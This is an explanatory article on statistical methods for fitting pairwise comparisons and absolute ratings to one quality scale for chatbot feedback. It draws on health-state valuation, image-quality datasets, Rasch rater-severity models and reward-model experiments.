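If D, with a quality of 3.5, is the top exemplar, outputs with qualities of 6 and 7 will both beat it nearly every time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same saturation with poorly chosen anchors. If the scale stops at 4, raters must either give both outputs a 4 or start reserving the 4 for the better one. Reserving it would undo the standard that D was meant to preserve. Raters therefore need an option for "better than the top exemplar", and a developer can extend the scale when raters begin to use that option often.

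Extending the set of exemplars works like replacing a single reference. Raters compare the new exemplars with old ones, whose values stay fixed. If a new response, E, beats D 73% of the time and another, F, beats D 88% of the time, E belongs at 4.5 and F at 5.5. Comparing F with E as well tests whether the distance from D to F equals the distance from D to E plus the distance from E to F.

The Australian grading project extended a scale in a similar way. It reused 115 of Humphry and Heldsinger's 160 stories alongside 164 new scripts, some from older students. The researchers combined 3,009 new comparisons with the original 3,532 and fitted one scale to all 324 scripts.

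Raters should also compare some of the old exemplars with each other again, to check whether their criteria have changed. If D used to beat C 73% of the time and now wins only half the time, 50 comparisons would usually be enough to notice. In the earlier example where raters stop caring about thoroughness, B drops below A, so the exemplars for scores of 1 and 2 are in the wrong order. Adding exemplars at the top can't fix that, so the developer has to scale the whole set again.

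Exemplars also work best for outputs that resemble them. The children in Humphry and Heldsinger's study wrote from different prompts, but they all wrote stories. A chatbot may produce a proof, a cover letter and medical advice, and a rater can't easily place a proof between two cover letters. Huynh and colleagues saw little benefit when their examples didn't match the judge's detailed yes-or-no questions. Agreement with people rose from .46 to .47 when GPT-4o was the judge and fell from .45 to .43 when Llama was. In Lail and Markham's test, by contrast, an example from another category helped as much as a good one from the same category, but neither helped much.

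One solution is to keep a separate set of exemplars for each type of task. Another is to store a large bank and retrieve the most relevant examples for each output, as *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes for an AI judge with 36 human-rated items. With retrieval, however, different outputs are judged against different examples. A 4 for a proof and a 4 for a cover letter mean the same quality only if raters have compared examples across the two tasks or otherwise put them on one scale.

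## How are comparisons and absolute judgments fitted to one scale?

Most hybrid formats produce both comparisons between outputs and judgments of single outputs. A statistical model can combine these into one set of quality scores and estimate how strict the raters were in each period.

### One quality, several thresholds

The model gives every output one latent quality, q, which stays the same as long as the output's text does. Each period t has its own acceptance threshold, r_t. The two kinds of judgment then follow the formulas for comparison and approval:

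P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B)

P(approve A in period t) = σ(q_A − r_t)

Multiplying the probabilities of all the judgments that raters actually made gives the *joint likelihood*. Software usually works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log L = Σ log σ(q_winner − q_loser) + Σ log σ(q_approved − r_t) + Σ log σ(r_t − q_rejected)

The program chooses the qualities and thresholds that maximize this sum. Threshold answers from anchored best-worst scaling fit the same formula because they are treated as comparisons with a threshold item. In a reward model, a neural network computes q, and each period adds only one number to learn.

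As with comparisons alone, adding the same number to every score and threshold changes none of these probabilities, so the developer has to fix one value. Suppose the developer sets output A from the running example to 0. Raters prefer B to A 73% of the time in both periods, so B is at 1.0. In the first period 62% approve of B, which puts it 0.5 above the threshold, so r_1 is 0.5. In the second period only 38% approve, which puts B 0.5 below the threshold, so r_2 is 1.5. B's text and its lead over A have not changed, so under the model the whole drop in approval comes from the threshold, which has risen by 1.0.

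Other outputs can test that explanation. C beats B 73% of the time, which puts C at 2.0, so its approval should have fallen from 82% to 62%. If approval stayed at 82%, a pure shift couldn't explain the data, and the developer should suspect that the raters' criteria changed.

Fitting comparisons and labels together also makes use of isolated labels. A thumbs-up on a response that nobody else rated gives little information about that response. But if comparisons have already placed 200 responses near the threshold, one label on each is enough to locate the threshold to within about ±0.3.

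### When nothing links the periods

Now suppose the developer replaces every output between the two periods, so raters see only A and B in the first and only two new outputs, X and Y, in the second. In both periods, 38% approve of the weaker output, 62% approve of the better one, and the better one wins 73% of the comparisons. Two explanations fit these results equally well.

| | Nothing changed | Quality and threshold both rose by 1.0 |
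|---|---|---|
| Quality of X | 0 | 1.0 |
| Quality of Y | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Threshold in the second period | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Approval of X | 38% | 38% |
| Approval of Y | 62% | 62% |
| Y beats X | 73% | 73% |
| *If raters also compared Y with B:* Y wins | 50% | 73% |
| *If raters also judged B again:* approval | 62% | 38% |

A rise of 5.0 in both, or a fall, would fit just as well. Collecting more judgments of X and Y doesn't help, because only the last two rows differ. The developer needs either repeated items or comparisons across periods. About 35 comparisons of Y with B would give an 80% chance of telling 73% from 50%.

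One way to check a dataset is to draw a point for every output and every threshold, and a line for every judgment. A comparison connects two outputs, and an approval or rejection connects an output to the threshold of its period. If the drawing has disconnected pieces, the data can't determine how far apart they are on the scale.

The program may still print an answer, because many programs combine the data with a *prior*, an assumption about likely values, such as that most scores lie near some average. If the periods are unlinked, the prior alone would determine whether the new outputs look better than the old ones.

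A link can also mislead if raters have changed their criteria. In the earlier example, raters stop caring about thoroughness, so B's perceived quality falls by 1.2 and A's doesn't change. A developer who links the periods through B alone would conclude that the threshold had risen by 1.2, while one who links them through A alone would conclude that it hadn't moved. A developer who uses several linking outputs with different strengths would see the disagreement.

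### Ratings need a location and a slope

Ratings on a longer scale can also stretch. A simple model is

rating = location + slope × q + random error

with a separate location and slope for each period. A shift changes the location, and a stretch changes the slope.

Suppose raters score outputs from 0 to 10, and at first give B (quality 1.0) a 5 and C (quality 2.0) a 7. Later they give the same two outputs a 4 and a 5. The slope has fallen from 2 points per unit of quality to 1, while the location has stayed at 3. A new output that now gets a 6 therefore has a quality of 3.0.

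If only B had been repeated, the drop from 5 to 4 could equally have been a shift of one point with the slope still at 2, and the new output's quality would be estimated as 2.0. With one repeated output, we can estimate the location or the slope, but not both. We can estimate both if we add a second repeated output of different quality, or comparisons. If raters still prefer C to B 73% of the time, the two are still one unit apart, even though their ratings are now closer together.

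For star ratings, a model can use a separate cutpoint for each step between adjacent ratings instead of a straight line. Approval is the special case with one cutpoint.

### Severe and lenient raters

Raters differ from one another much as periods do. *Rasch models*, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, give each rater a *severity*, which acts as a personal threshold. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply a version called the many-facet Rasch model to hate speech. Raters answer ten questions about each social media comment, such as whether it is insulting or calls for violence. The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose category k rather than the category below it:

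log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high answer to this question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the extra step needed for category k. With a single yes-or-no question, this becomes the approval formula, with θ as the quality and δ + α + τ as the threshold. If a colleague approves of B 62% of the time, a rater whose severity is 1.0 higher would approve of it 38% of the time.

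Raters' batches need to overlap, because otherwise a harsh rater judging good outputs looks the same as a lenient rater judging poor ones. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human raters, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning here that they more readily identified signs of hatefulness. A developer could place new human raters or a new AI judge on an existing quality scale in the same way.

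A rater's severity can vary by question, though. When the researchers allowed for this, severity differed significantly from the model's overall level in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. The language models had an especially low threshold for applying the general label "hate speech", but generally a high one for labeling a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for genocide. Correcting all of a model's answers by the same amount would therefore overcorrect some questions and undercorrect others.

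Asking the questions in reverse order also made most of the models rate more severely, significantly so for four of them. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it nearly halved the odds of choosing the next category up. Someone who didn't know the form had changed could easily mistake this for a change in the rater.

The study also links two scales through a deliberately chosen question. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one scale to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings, and the two ordered the comments similarly (a correlation of .92). But only distances within each scale were comparable, so they shifted one scale until the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. Choosing a different question would have changed how far all the others appeared to have moved.

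### Health states between dead and full health

Health economists use a joint model to estimate how much an illness lowers the value of a year of life. Health systems use these values when choosing which treatments to fund. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire rates a person's health at one of five levels of difficulty in each of five areas, such as mobility and pain, giving 3,125 possible health states. Researchers survey the public about a small selection of these states and estimate values for the rest.

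In a *time trade-off*, someone decides how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years in a given health state. If the answer is seven, the state's value is 0.7. Full health is 1 and being dead is 0, so the scale has a zero point and a unit. States that people consider worse than being dead have negative values.

The same people also choose between pairs of health states. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* (Feng, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) notes that these choices leave the zero point undetermined, as comparisons usually do, because the value of full health cancels out.

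Ramos-Goñi, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2014), in *Valuation and modeling of EQ-5D-5L health states using a hybrid approach*, combined the two. If V is the value of a health state, and a person's trade-off gives it the value v, the joint likelihood is

L = ∏ N(v; V, s) × ∏ σ((V_chosen − V_rejected) / θ)

N is the height of a normal curve centered on V with standard deviation s, so trade-offs far from V count as improbable. The second part is the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra factor, θ, which here converts between the units of the two tasks. The approval model above has no such factor because it assumes raters are equally consistent in both tasks. If they aren't, it needs one too, such as k in σ(k(q − r_t)).

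In the Spanish study, 1,000 people each made 10 trade-offs and 7 choices, and the analysis kept 973 of them. Fitted separately, each kind of data produced some illogical results. Being unable to carry out usual activities came out 0.030 better than having severe problems with them in the trade-off data, and moderate problems came out 0.008 better than slight ones in the choice data. The joint model put both pairs in the right order, although neither difference was statistically significant. Its values ran from 1 for full health to −0.224 for the worst state.

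The method didn't remove every rater effect, as values still differed significantly between the 33 interviewers. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues were therefore cautious about recommending their values for practical use. Other countries have nevertheless adopted the approach. In *A systematic review of the methodologies and modelling approaches*, Rowen, Mukuria and McDool (2022) found that 17 of 27 national sets of values came from hybrid models and the other 10 from trade-offs alone. Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024) also used a hybrid model for Norway's values.

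The English version allows for differences in how people use the scale. Feng and colleagues multiplied the loss of value from any health problem by a personal factor, and found that respondents fell into three groups of roughly similar size, with factors of about 1.0, 2.1 and 3.6. A problem that lowered a state's value by 0.1 for the first group would lower it by 0.36 for the third. Full health is 1 for all three groups, so their scales are stretched relative to one another but not shifted.

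The survey allowed no value below −1, so Feng and colleagues read an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower". They treated answers of 1 and some answers of 0 similarly. This put the worst health state at −0.285, compared with −0.110 when they took every answer literally. A five-star rating may likewise mean "five or better", and averaging such ratings will understate the quality of excellent outputs.

A developer has to choose the fixed points on a scale for chatbot answers, such as the option to reject every answer or a stored reference response, because chatbot answers have no natural equivalents of death and full health.

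### Linking collections of images

Image researchers have used a joint model to merge datasets that different laboratories collected on different scales, a problem much like merging ratings from different years. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) combined four collections containing 4,159 images with distortions such as blur and compression. Some came with ratings and others with comparisons.

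Their model converts the ratings in each collection to a common scale:

q = a × rating + b

Each collection has its own a, b and amount of random error. The researchers set every undistorted original to zero and defined one unit as the difference at which 75% of people choose the better image. They also used a prior to keep the gap between two images finite when everyone prefers the same one.

To link the collections, they recruited 20 people to make 6,000 new comparisons, many of them between images from different collections. That was little work compared with the more than 500,000 comparisons used for the largest of the four. They left some comparisons between collections out of the fitting and used them to test the merged scale. Differences on the scale correlated at .71 with how often people preferred one image to the other. An earlier method, which aligned collections with automatic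 measures of image quality, reached .56, but it was at a disadvantage because it used no human comparisons between collections.

Developers have good reason to collect linking judgments instead of relying on a reward model to line up separate periods, even though the model scores every output with the same network. Mikhailiuk and colleagues tried something similar with images, training a neural network to give every image a common score and to convert that score to each collection's own scale, without showing it any comparisons between collections. The correlation was only .27. Language models may do better, because they start with far more knowledge of their subject.

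### Comparing only where ratings tie

Comparing every pair takes a lot of work, and many of the results are obvious. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings to choose which pairs to compare. A light field is an image that records a scene from many viewpoints. In the study, 50 people judged 144 processed versions of eight scenes. They first rated each version against the original as the same, slightly worse, worse or much worse. Each viewer then compared up to 200 pairs in which they had personally rated both versions "slightly worse" or both "worse".

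The researchers convert the ratings into comparisons. If a viewer rated one version higher than another, it counts as a win, and equal ratings count as half a win for each. If the viewer also chose between the two directly, that choice replaces the tie. The researchers then fit one scale to all the wins using Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and set the original's score to zero. Each person made about 188 comparisons on average, whereas comparing all versions of every scene would have taken 1,236.

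Two laboratories using this method produced very similar rankings (a correlation of .94). The choices also added information that the ratings missed. The researchers left out one viewer at a time and predicted that viewer's choices from everyone else's judgments. The average log probability of the actual choices rose from −1.12 using ratings alone to −1.06 using both ratings and choices.

But both figures are worse than −0.69, the score for assigning a 50% chance to every choice. The scale therefore overstated the differences between these pairs. That may be partly because the test contained only pairs the viewer had already rated as equal. The method also treats a win inferred from ratings the same as a direct choice, without a factor like θ to allow for differences in consistency.

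For chatbot responses, this design would save raters from comparing answers they already consider far apart. A rater's severity cancels out when both ratings come from the same session. If a developer compared a January rating with a June one, a rise in the rater's standards would count as a win for the January response.

### Scoring several items side by side

A single task can also collect both comparisons and absolute judgments. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) describes EASL, a method in which annotators see five items together and score each from 0 to 100. The scores show where each item stands on the scale and how it compares with the other four.

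EASL represents what it has learned about each item as a *beta distribution*, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1. For each new score s, converted to a fraction, the method adds s to α and 1 − s to β. The estimate is the peak of the curve:

estimate = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

An item with scores of 60 and 80 has α = 2.4 and β = 1.6, so its estimate is 1.4 / 2, or 0.70. With these starting values, the estimate is always the average of the item's scores. The distribution also gives a measure of uncertainty. In each round, EASL selects the most uncertain items and tends to show them alongside items with similar estimates, so annotators spend more of their time on items that are hard to tell apart.

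In two experiments, one on how frequently verbs are used and one on how liberal or conservative statements are, EASL needed about two annotations per item to match three ordinary ratings. A version that used only the order of the five items was also efficient, but it compressed the scores toward the middle. On a scale from 0 (very conservative) to 100 (very liberal), it gave the statement "democrats are corrupt" a score of 30, while EASL gave it 7 and the original dataset gave it 0. EASL had some advantage because the dataset's own scores came from ratings. But scores based only on order, like best-worst scores, can't show where a whole collection falls on the scale.

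EASL doesn't estimate a threshold or a location for the raters. If raters became 10 points harsher halfway through a project, items that received more of their scores in the second half would appear worse. A developer could fix this by keeping EASL's method of selecting items but analyzing the scores with a model that has a location and slope for each period.

### What if the two tasks measure different things?

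All these methods assume that comparisons and absolute judgments reflect the same underlying quantity. Rowen and colleagues describe the version of this assumption used in health research, which is that both tasks measure the same values on scales that differ by a constant proportion.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues point out that the gap between what people choose and what they say things are worth is one of the most replicated findings in preference research. When choosing between two options, people tend to favor the one that is better on the most important feature and pay too little attention to how much better it is. Answers to trade-off questions have other biases, such as a reluctance to give up years of life. The researchers combined the two methods because they trusted neither alone, but they didn't claim that the biases would cancel out.

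When the tasks disagree, the joint model's estimate falls between their results. Suppose comparisons put B 1.0 above A, but raters approve of both equally often. With 200 comparisons and 200 approval judgments of each output, the model would estimate B's lead at 0.63. Neither task supports that figure, and collecting more comparisons alone would move it toward 1.0.

A conversion factor can hide part of the disagreement between comparisons and absolute judgments. If comparisons put B one unit above A and C one unit above B, and approval rates put both gaps at 0.5, a factor of 0.5 reconciles the two. If approval rates instead put B 0.2 above A and C 0.8 above B, no single factor will work. A developer therefore needs at least three outputs of different quality to test whether one factor is enough.

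Analysts can test whether comparisons and absolute judgments belong on one scale by fitting each kind separately and checking whether the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie close to a straight line. *An EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Vietnam* (2020) examined whether the two kinds of data could be combined before choosing a hybrid model. Rowen and colleagues found that only ten studies had made such a check. In one of them, in Peru, the researchers concluded that the data didn't belong together and fitted no joint model.

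## What do ratings add once comparisons are available?

A joint model treats ratings as evidence of how good an output is. A skeptic would object that one rater's 7 may be another's 4, and that the step from 4 to 5 may be bigger for one rater than for the next. If nobody knows how raters turn quality into numbers, only the order of a rater's scores can be trusted, and comparisons give that order directly. John Langford, program chair of a machine learning conference in 2012, reported that normalizing reviewers' scores to correct for such differences was "significantly harmful".

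Wang and Shah (2018) cite Langford's experience in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, but they also prove, contrary to the skeptic's conclusion, that scores can contain usable information beyond their order, even when every rater's scale is arbitrary.

### Learning from scores on unknown scales

The proof assumes very little about raters. Output i has a true value x_i, and rater j gives it the score f_j(x_i), where f_j can be any function that gives better outputs higher scores. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the functions and the values while trying to make the method fail.

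In the simplest case, there are two outputs and two raters, and a coin flip decides who scores which output. Neither rater scores both, so no rater's scores put the outputs in order, and a method that ignores the values of the scores can only guess which output is better.

Suppose the outputs are B and C from the running example, with qualities 1.5 and 2.5. A strict rater reports the quality exactly, and a lenient one adds 3. Whichever output the lenient rater sees gets the higher score, so always choosing the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. They use a random one, which chooses the output with the higher score with probability

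(1 + w(gap)) / 2, where for example w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap)

The rule nearly always follows a large gap between the scores, and treats a small one almost as a coin flip.

| Assignment | B's score | C's score | Chance of correctly choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater scores B, lenient rater scores C | 1.5 | 5.5 | 90% |
| Lenient rater scores B, strict rater scores C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 17% |

The average is 53%, above half because leniency and quality add up when the lenient rater scores the better output and partly cancel when that rater scores the worse one. C leads by 4.0 in the first row and trails by 2.0 in the second. Because each rater would score C above B, C's two margins always sum to more than zero, counting a deficit as negative. C therefore either leads both times or leads by more than it trails, and the rule treats the bigger gap as more reliable.

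The gain over guessing can be tiny. If the lenient rater adds 10 instead of 3, the rule is right 50.4% of the time, and the theorem guarantees only "more than half". In a simulation with values between 0 and 1 and one rater who added 1 to every score, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing (45.5% instead of 50%). With two perfectly calibrated raters, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, but choosing the higher score would have made none. Protecting against the worst case therefore sacrifices much accuracy when raters are reliable.

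Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings in which each rater scores a different pair of outputs. Their method starts from a ranking that agrees with all the comparisons and uses the scores only to order neighboring outputs whose order the comparisons don't settle. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, this method recovers the whole ranking more often than any method that ignores the scores.

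The coin flip matters a great deal when standards move. If January's raters are more lenient and always score the older output, B, only the case in the table's second row occurs, and the rule is right 17% of the time. A developer relying on the theorem would have to mix old and new outputs at random across periods.

### Do ratings and comparisons pick the same winner?

Wang and Shah also assume that a rater's scores put items in the same order as that rater's comparisons, but they warn that this may fail in crowdwork, where people spend little time on each question. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this assumption on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Some crowdworkers rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and chose the better one or "equal". The table compares the combined judgments from the two formats.

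| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats chose the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tied, comparisons chose a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings chose a winner, comparisons tied | 17.5% |
| The formats chose opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons conflicted in 59% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, apparently because it swapped the figures for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the same tasks.) They agreed on the other 41%, which is not much better than the 33% or so expected if the two formats were unrelated but produced ties and winners at the same rates.

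Three quarters of the conflicts involved a tie, and many of these are hardly contradictions. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and raters gave many of them a perfect 7. Two answers can both deserve a 7 even if one is slightly better, and only a comparison can record that difference. Reversals, where the two formats produced different winners, are harder to explain this way. They occurred in about a third of the cases where both formats produced a winner.

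The raters and the people comparing answers were also asked different questions. The rating instructions defined a 7 as an answer the rater could not think of a way to improve, while the comparison instructions asked for the "least wrong" output. Both listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, but people can weigh these differently when they look for flaws in one answer than when they choose between two. For one pair, the people comparing answers preferred a dense answer and found the other dull, while the raters marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes a case that went the other way, so neither format seems to favor density consistently.

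Changing the wording might not have been enough. Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 ratings with both answers in view. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings disagreed with the ratings of each answer on its own about which answer was better or whether they tied. But nobody repeated the separate ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from seeing the other answer rather than from ordinary inconsistency.

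Inconsistency between workers is also a serious problem for the main result. Thirteen workers did the ratings and another thirteen did the comparisons, so differences between the formats can't be separated from differences between the people. Within the comparison task, one worker's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half a match counted when only one side said "equal".

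People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for those called "slightly better". In Bansal and colleagues' data, when a comparison had a winner, the ratings favored the same answer 40% of the time, tied 40% and favored the other answer 20%. The studies used different questions and answers, but the gap between 68% and 40% suggests that random inconsistency explains only part of the conflict between ratings and comparisons. Coarse ratings that produce ties probably explain much of the rest.

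In a small follow-up, Bansal and colleagues gave the rating and comparison tasks to the newer GPT-4. Its answers conflicted 50% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The closest later test with people used paintings instead of text. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and also compare them in pairs. Using the same experts for both tasks removed the difference between groups of raters. The experts' rankings agreed better when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect) than on ratings (0.697). The advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each task.

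The ratings were still useful for fixing the scale. Zhao and colleagues picked paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used them to anchor the scores from comparisons. They calculated the scores with two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with the anchors, and by 0.28 without them. Comparisons alone therefore left the scores more dependent on the analyst's choice of method. The smaller difference doesn't show that the anchors were in the right places, since both methods used the same ones.

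Rating each output separately can also make AI judges less susceptible to bias. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that distracting features changed about 35% of AI judges' pairwise choices but only 9% of their absolute scores. Jeong, Park and colleagues, in *The Comparative Trap*, likewise found that direct comparison worsened AI judges' bias toward wordy and authoritative answers. Part of the gap may come from the scales, since a slight bias can flip a close choice without moving a coarse score to the next number. Even so, comparisons may not always be the more reliable format for AI judges.

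### What the conflict did to trained models

A reward model learns the preferences in its labels, so Bansal and colleagues trained one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People then compared the selected answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

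When people compared the answers directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. But when people rated each answer separately and the higher rating counted as a win, the two reward models did about equally well. The one trained on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.0 points, and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3.

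Ties may explain some of this, because each one counts as half a win and pulls win rates toward 50%. They can't easily explain all of it, since the ratings model gained about the same under both evaluations (5.3 and 5.0 points). Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation tends to favor the model trained on the same kind of feedback. In this experiment, a team that had collected only comparisons, for both training and testing, would have seen a gain of 11.2 points without knowing that the gain was less than half as large when measured with separate ratings.

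### Ratings, preferences and reasons for the same answers

A fair comparison of the two kinds of training requires both kinds of labels for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dataset, built at NVIDIA. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote their reasons. They could not choose a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

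The preferences correlated at .90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, much closer agreement than in Bansal and colleagues' study. The same people gave both labels in one sitting, with both answers in view, and probably tried to be consistent. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preference labels for each pair, which removes much of the noise. The correlation shows that ratings and comparisons can agree under favorable conditions, but not that they will agree when collected separately.

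Comparisons recorded finer differences than ratings did. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned by *regression*, which means that it learned to predict each answer's helpfulness rating. Others used Bradley–Terry training, some with the margin that Meta had tried for Llama 2 and some with a new *scaled loss*:

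loss = −m log σ(lead)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Unlike a margin, m doesn't demand a minimum lead.

The regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The table shows the scores of the Bradley–Terry models, which started from either the original Llama model or the regression model.

| Use of preference strength | Started from Llama | Started from the regression model |
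|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful with the best version of each (93.0 and 92.7). Starting from the regression model raised all three Bradley–Terry scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that ratings add something to comparisons. Adding comparisons to ratings helped less, since only the scaled loss improved on the regression model, by 0.7 points. The benchmark has 2,985 items, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

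The written reasons didn't help. A model that learned to explain its preference before choosing scored 88.1, while one that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The dataset was small and the annotators wrote freely, so more structured reasons might work better.

A final step called extrapolation, which pushes the model's weights further in the direction the comparison training had moved them, raised the combined model's score to 94.1. That put it first among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench on October 1, 2024. A chatbot trained with it also ranked first on Arena-Hard, with 85.0. Those rankings are now more than two years old, and RewardBench has a newer version, so they don't show how the model compares today. The comparison between training methods holds up better, because every model in it had the same starting point and learned from the same answers.

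Combining the labels in this order lost the absolute scale, though. The regression model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and Wang and colleagues warn that they are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt. They recommend the regression model for filtering training data by a fixed threshold. The ratings had improved the ranking, but the later comparison training did nothing to preserve their zero point. A joint likelihood avoids this problem by fitting both kinds of judgment at once.

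The annotators also gave a direct absolute judgment, "neither response is valid", but the researchers excluded those answers from the preference data. Those labels may have been among the most useful for a developer who needs to know when a chatbot should decline to answer.

### Marking errors in two translations at once

Comparisons can also improve absolute judgments. Professional translators often evaluate machine translation by marking each error's type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. The score is absolute because a translation with no errors scores zero whatever else the translator has seen. But a translator may mark an error in one translation and overlook the same error in another.

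*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing two translations side by side would prevent this. The same three professionals judged each translation in both layouts, using the same instructions for marking errors. The table shows how consistently they marked an error that appeared in two translations of the same text.

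| Pair of translations | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese to English, not shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English to German, shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English to German, not shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% |

Some improvement in consistency is almost inevitable when both translations are on the screen, because someone who has just marked an error on the left can see the same words on the right. Stronger evidence comes from the rows for translations *not* shown together, where consistency still rose by about 20 points, perhaps because seeing pairs taught the annotators what to look for.

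Agreement between annotators also rose, from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators only chose the better translation without marking errors, agreement was 0.24 for both. So detailed absolute judgments made side by side were at least as reproducible as simple choices. But the simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

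Song and colleagues found that showing translations side by side helped annotators find subtle errors they had overlooked, without changing the absolute evaluations of the systems. Ratings of chatbot answers might be less stable across layouts, because an error label refers to particular words, whereas "5 out of 7" leaves the rater to decide what counts. Bansal and colleagues' side-by-side ratings were often inconsistent with the separate ones. Song and colleagues also didn't repeat the task months later, so they didn't test whether annotators' standards change over time. An annotator whose idea of a "major" error has changed could still apply the new standard consistently to both translations on the screen.

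### Paying for the cheaper kind of feedback

A developer who can collect both ratings and comparisons also has to decide which to use for each output. Researchers study such decisions as *bandit problems*, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how good they are. The algorithm's *regret* is the total value lost by choosing inferior options.

In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm gets two kinds of feedback in every round. It picks one option for an absolute judgment, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and two options for a comparison. A weight α sets how much regret from absolute judgments counts, and 1 − α is the weight for comparisons. For each inferior option k, the lowest achievable regret is then roughly proportional to

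min(α / a_k, (1 − α) / d_k) × log T

where a_k is how much less often option k gets approval than the best option does, d_k is how far the best option's win rate against k exceeds 50%, and T is the number of rounds. (This simple version assumes that comparing k with the best option is the most efficient comparison.)

Smaller gaps lead to larger total losses. Detecting a gap takes a number of trials proportional to 1/gap², and each trial loses an amount proportional to the gap, so the total loss is proportional to 1/gap.

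Suppose both kinds of regret count equally, so α is 0.5. Option X gets approval 10 percentage points less often than the best option and loses 80% of comparisons with it. Option Y gets approval 40 points less often but loses only 60% of comparisons. Leaving out log T, the costs are:

| Option | Absolute judgments | Comparisons | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Y | 1.25 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
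| Total | 6.25 | 6.67 | 2.92 |

For each option, the algorithm does best to get all its information from whichever kind of feedback provides it with less loss, because both the information and the losses from the two kinds add up. Using only one kind of feedback for both options would more than double the total loss here.

A real algorithm doesn't know the gaps beforehand. The simpler of the paper's two methods keeps one list of candidates and drops an option once either kind of feedback shows it is inferior. The other method estimates which kind of feedback adds less regret for each option. Under the same assumption as the formula, its regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

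The result holds without the Bradley–Terry model, but it requires absolute judgments and comparisons to put the options in the same order, which the reversals in Bansal and colleagues' data call into question. It also assumes that every option's approval rate and win rates stay fixed, so raters' standards can't move.

If raters became stricter partway through, an option they had mostly judged before the change would keep an inflated average, as happens when a developer pools old and new labels. An algorithm that had chosen absolute judgments as the more efficient way to test that option would rarely run the comparison that could reveal the error.
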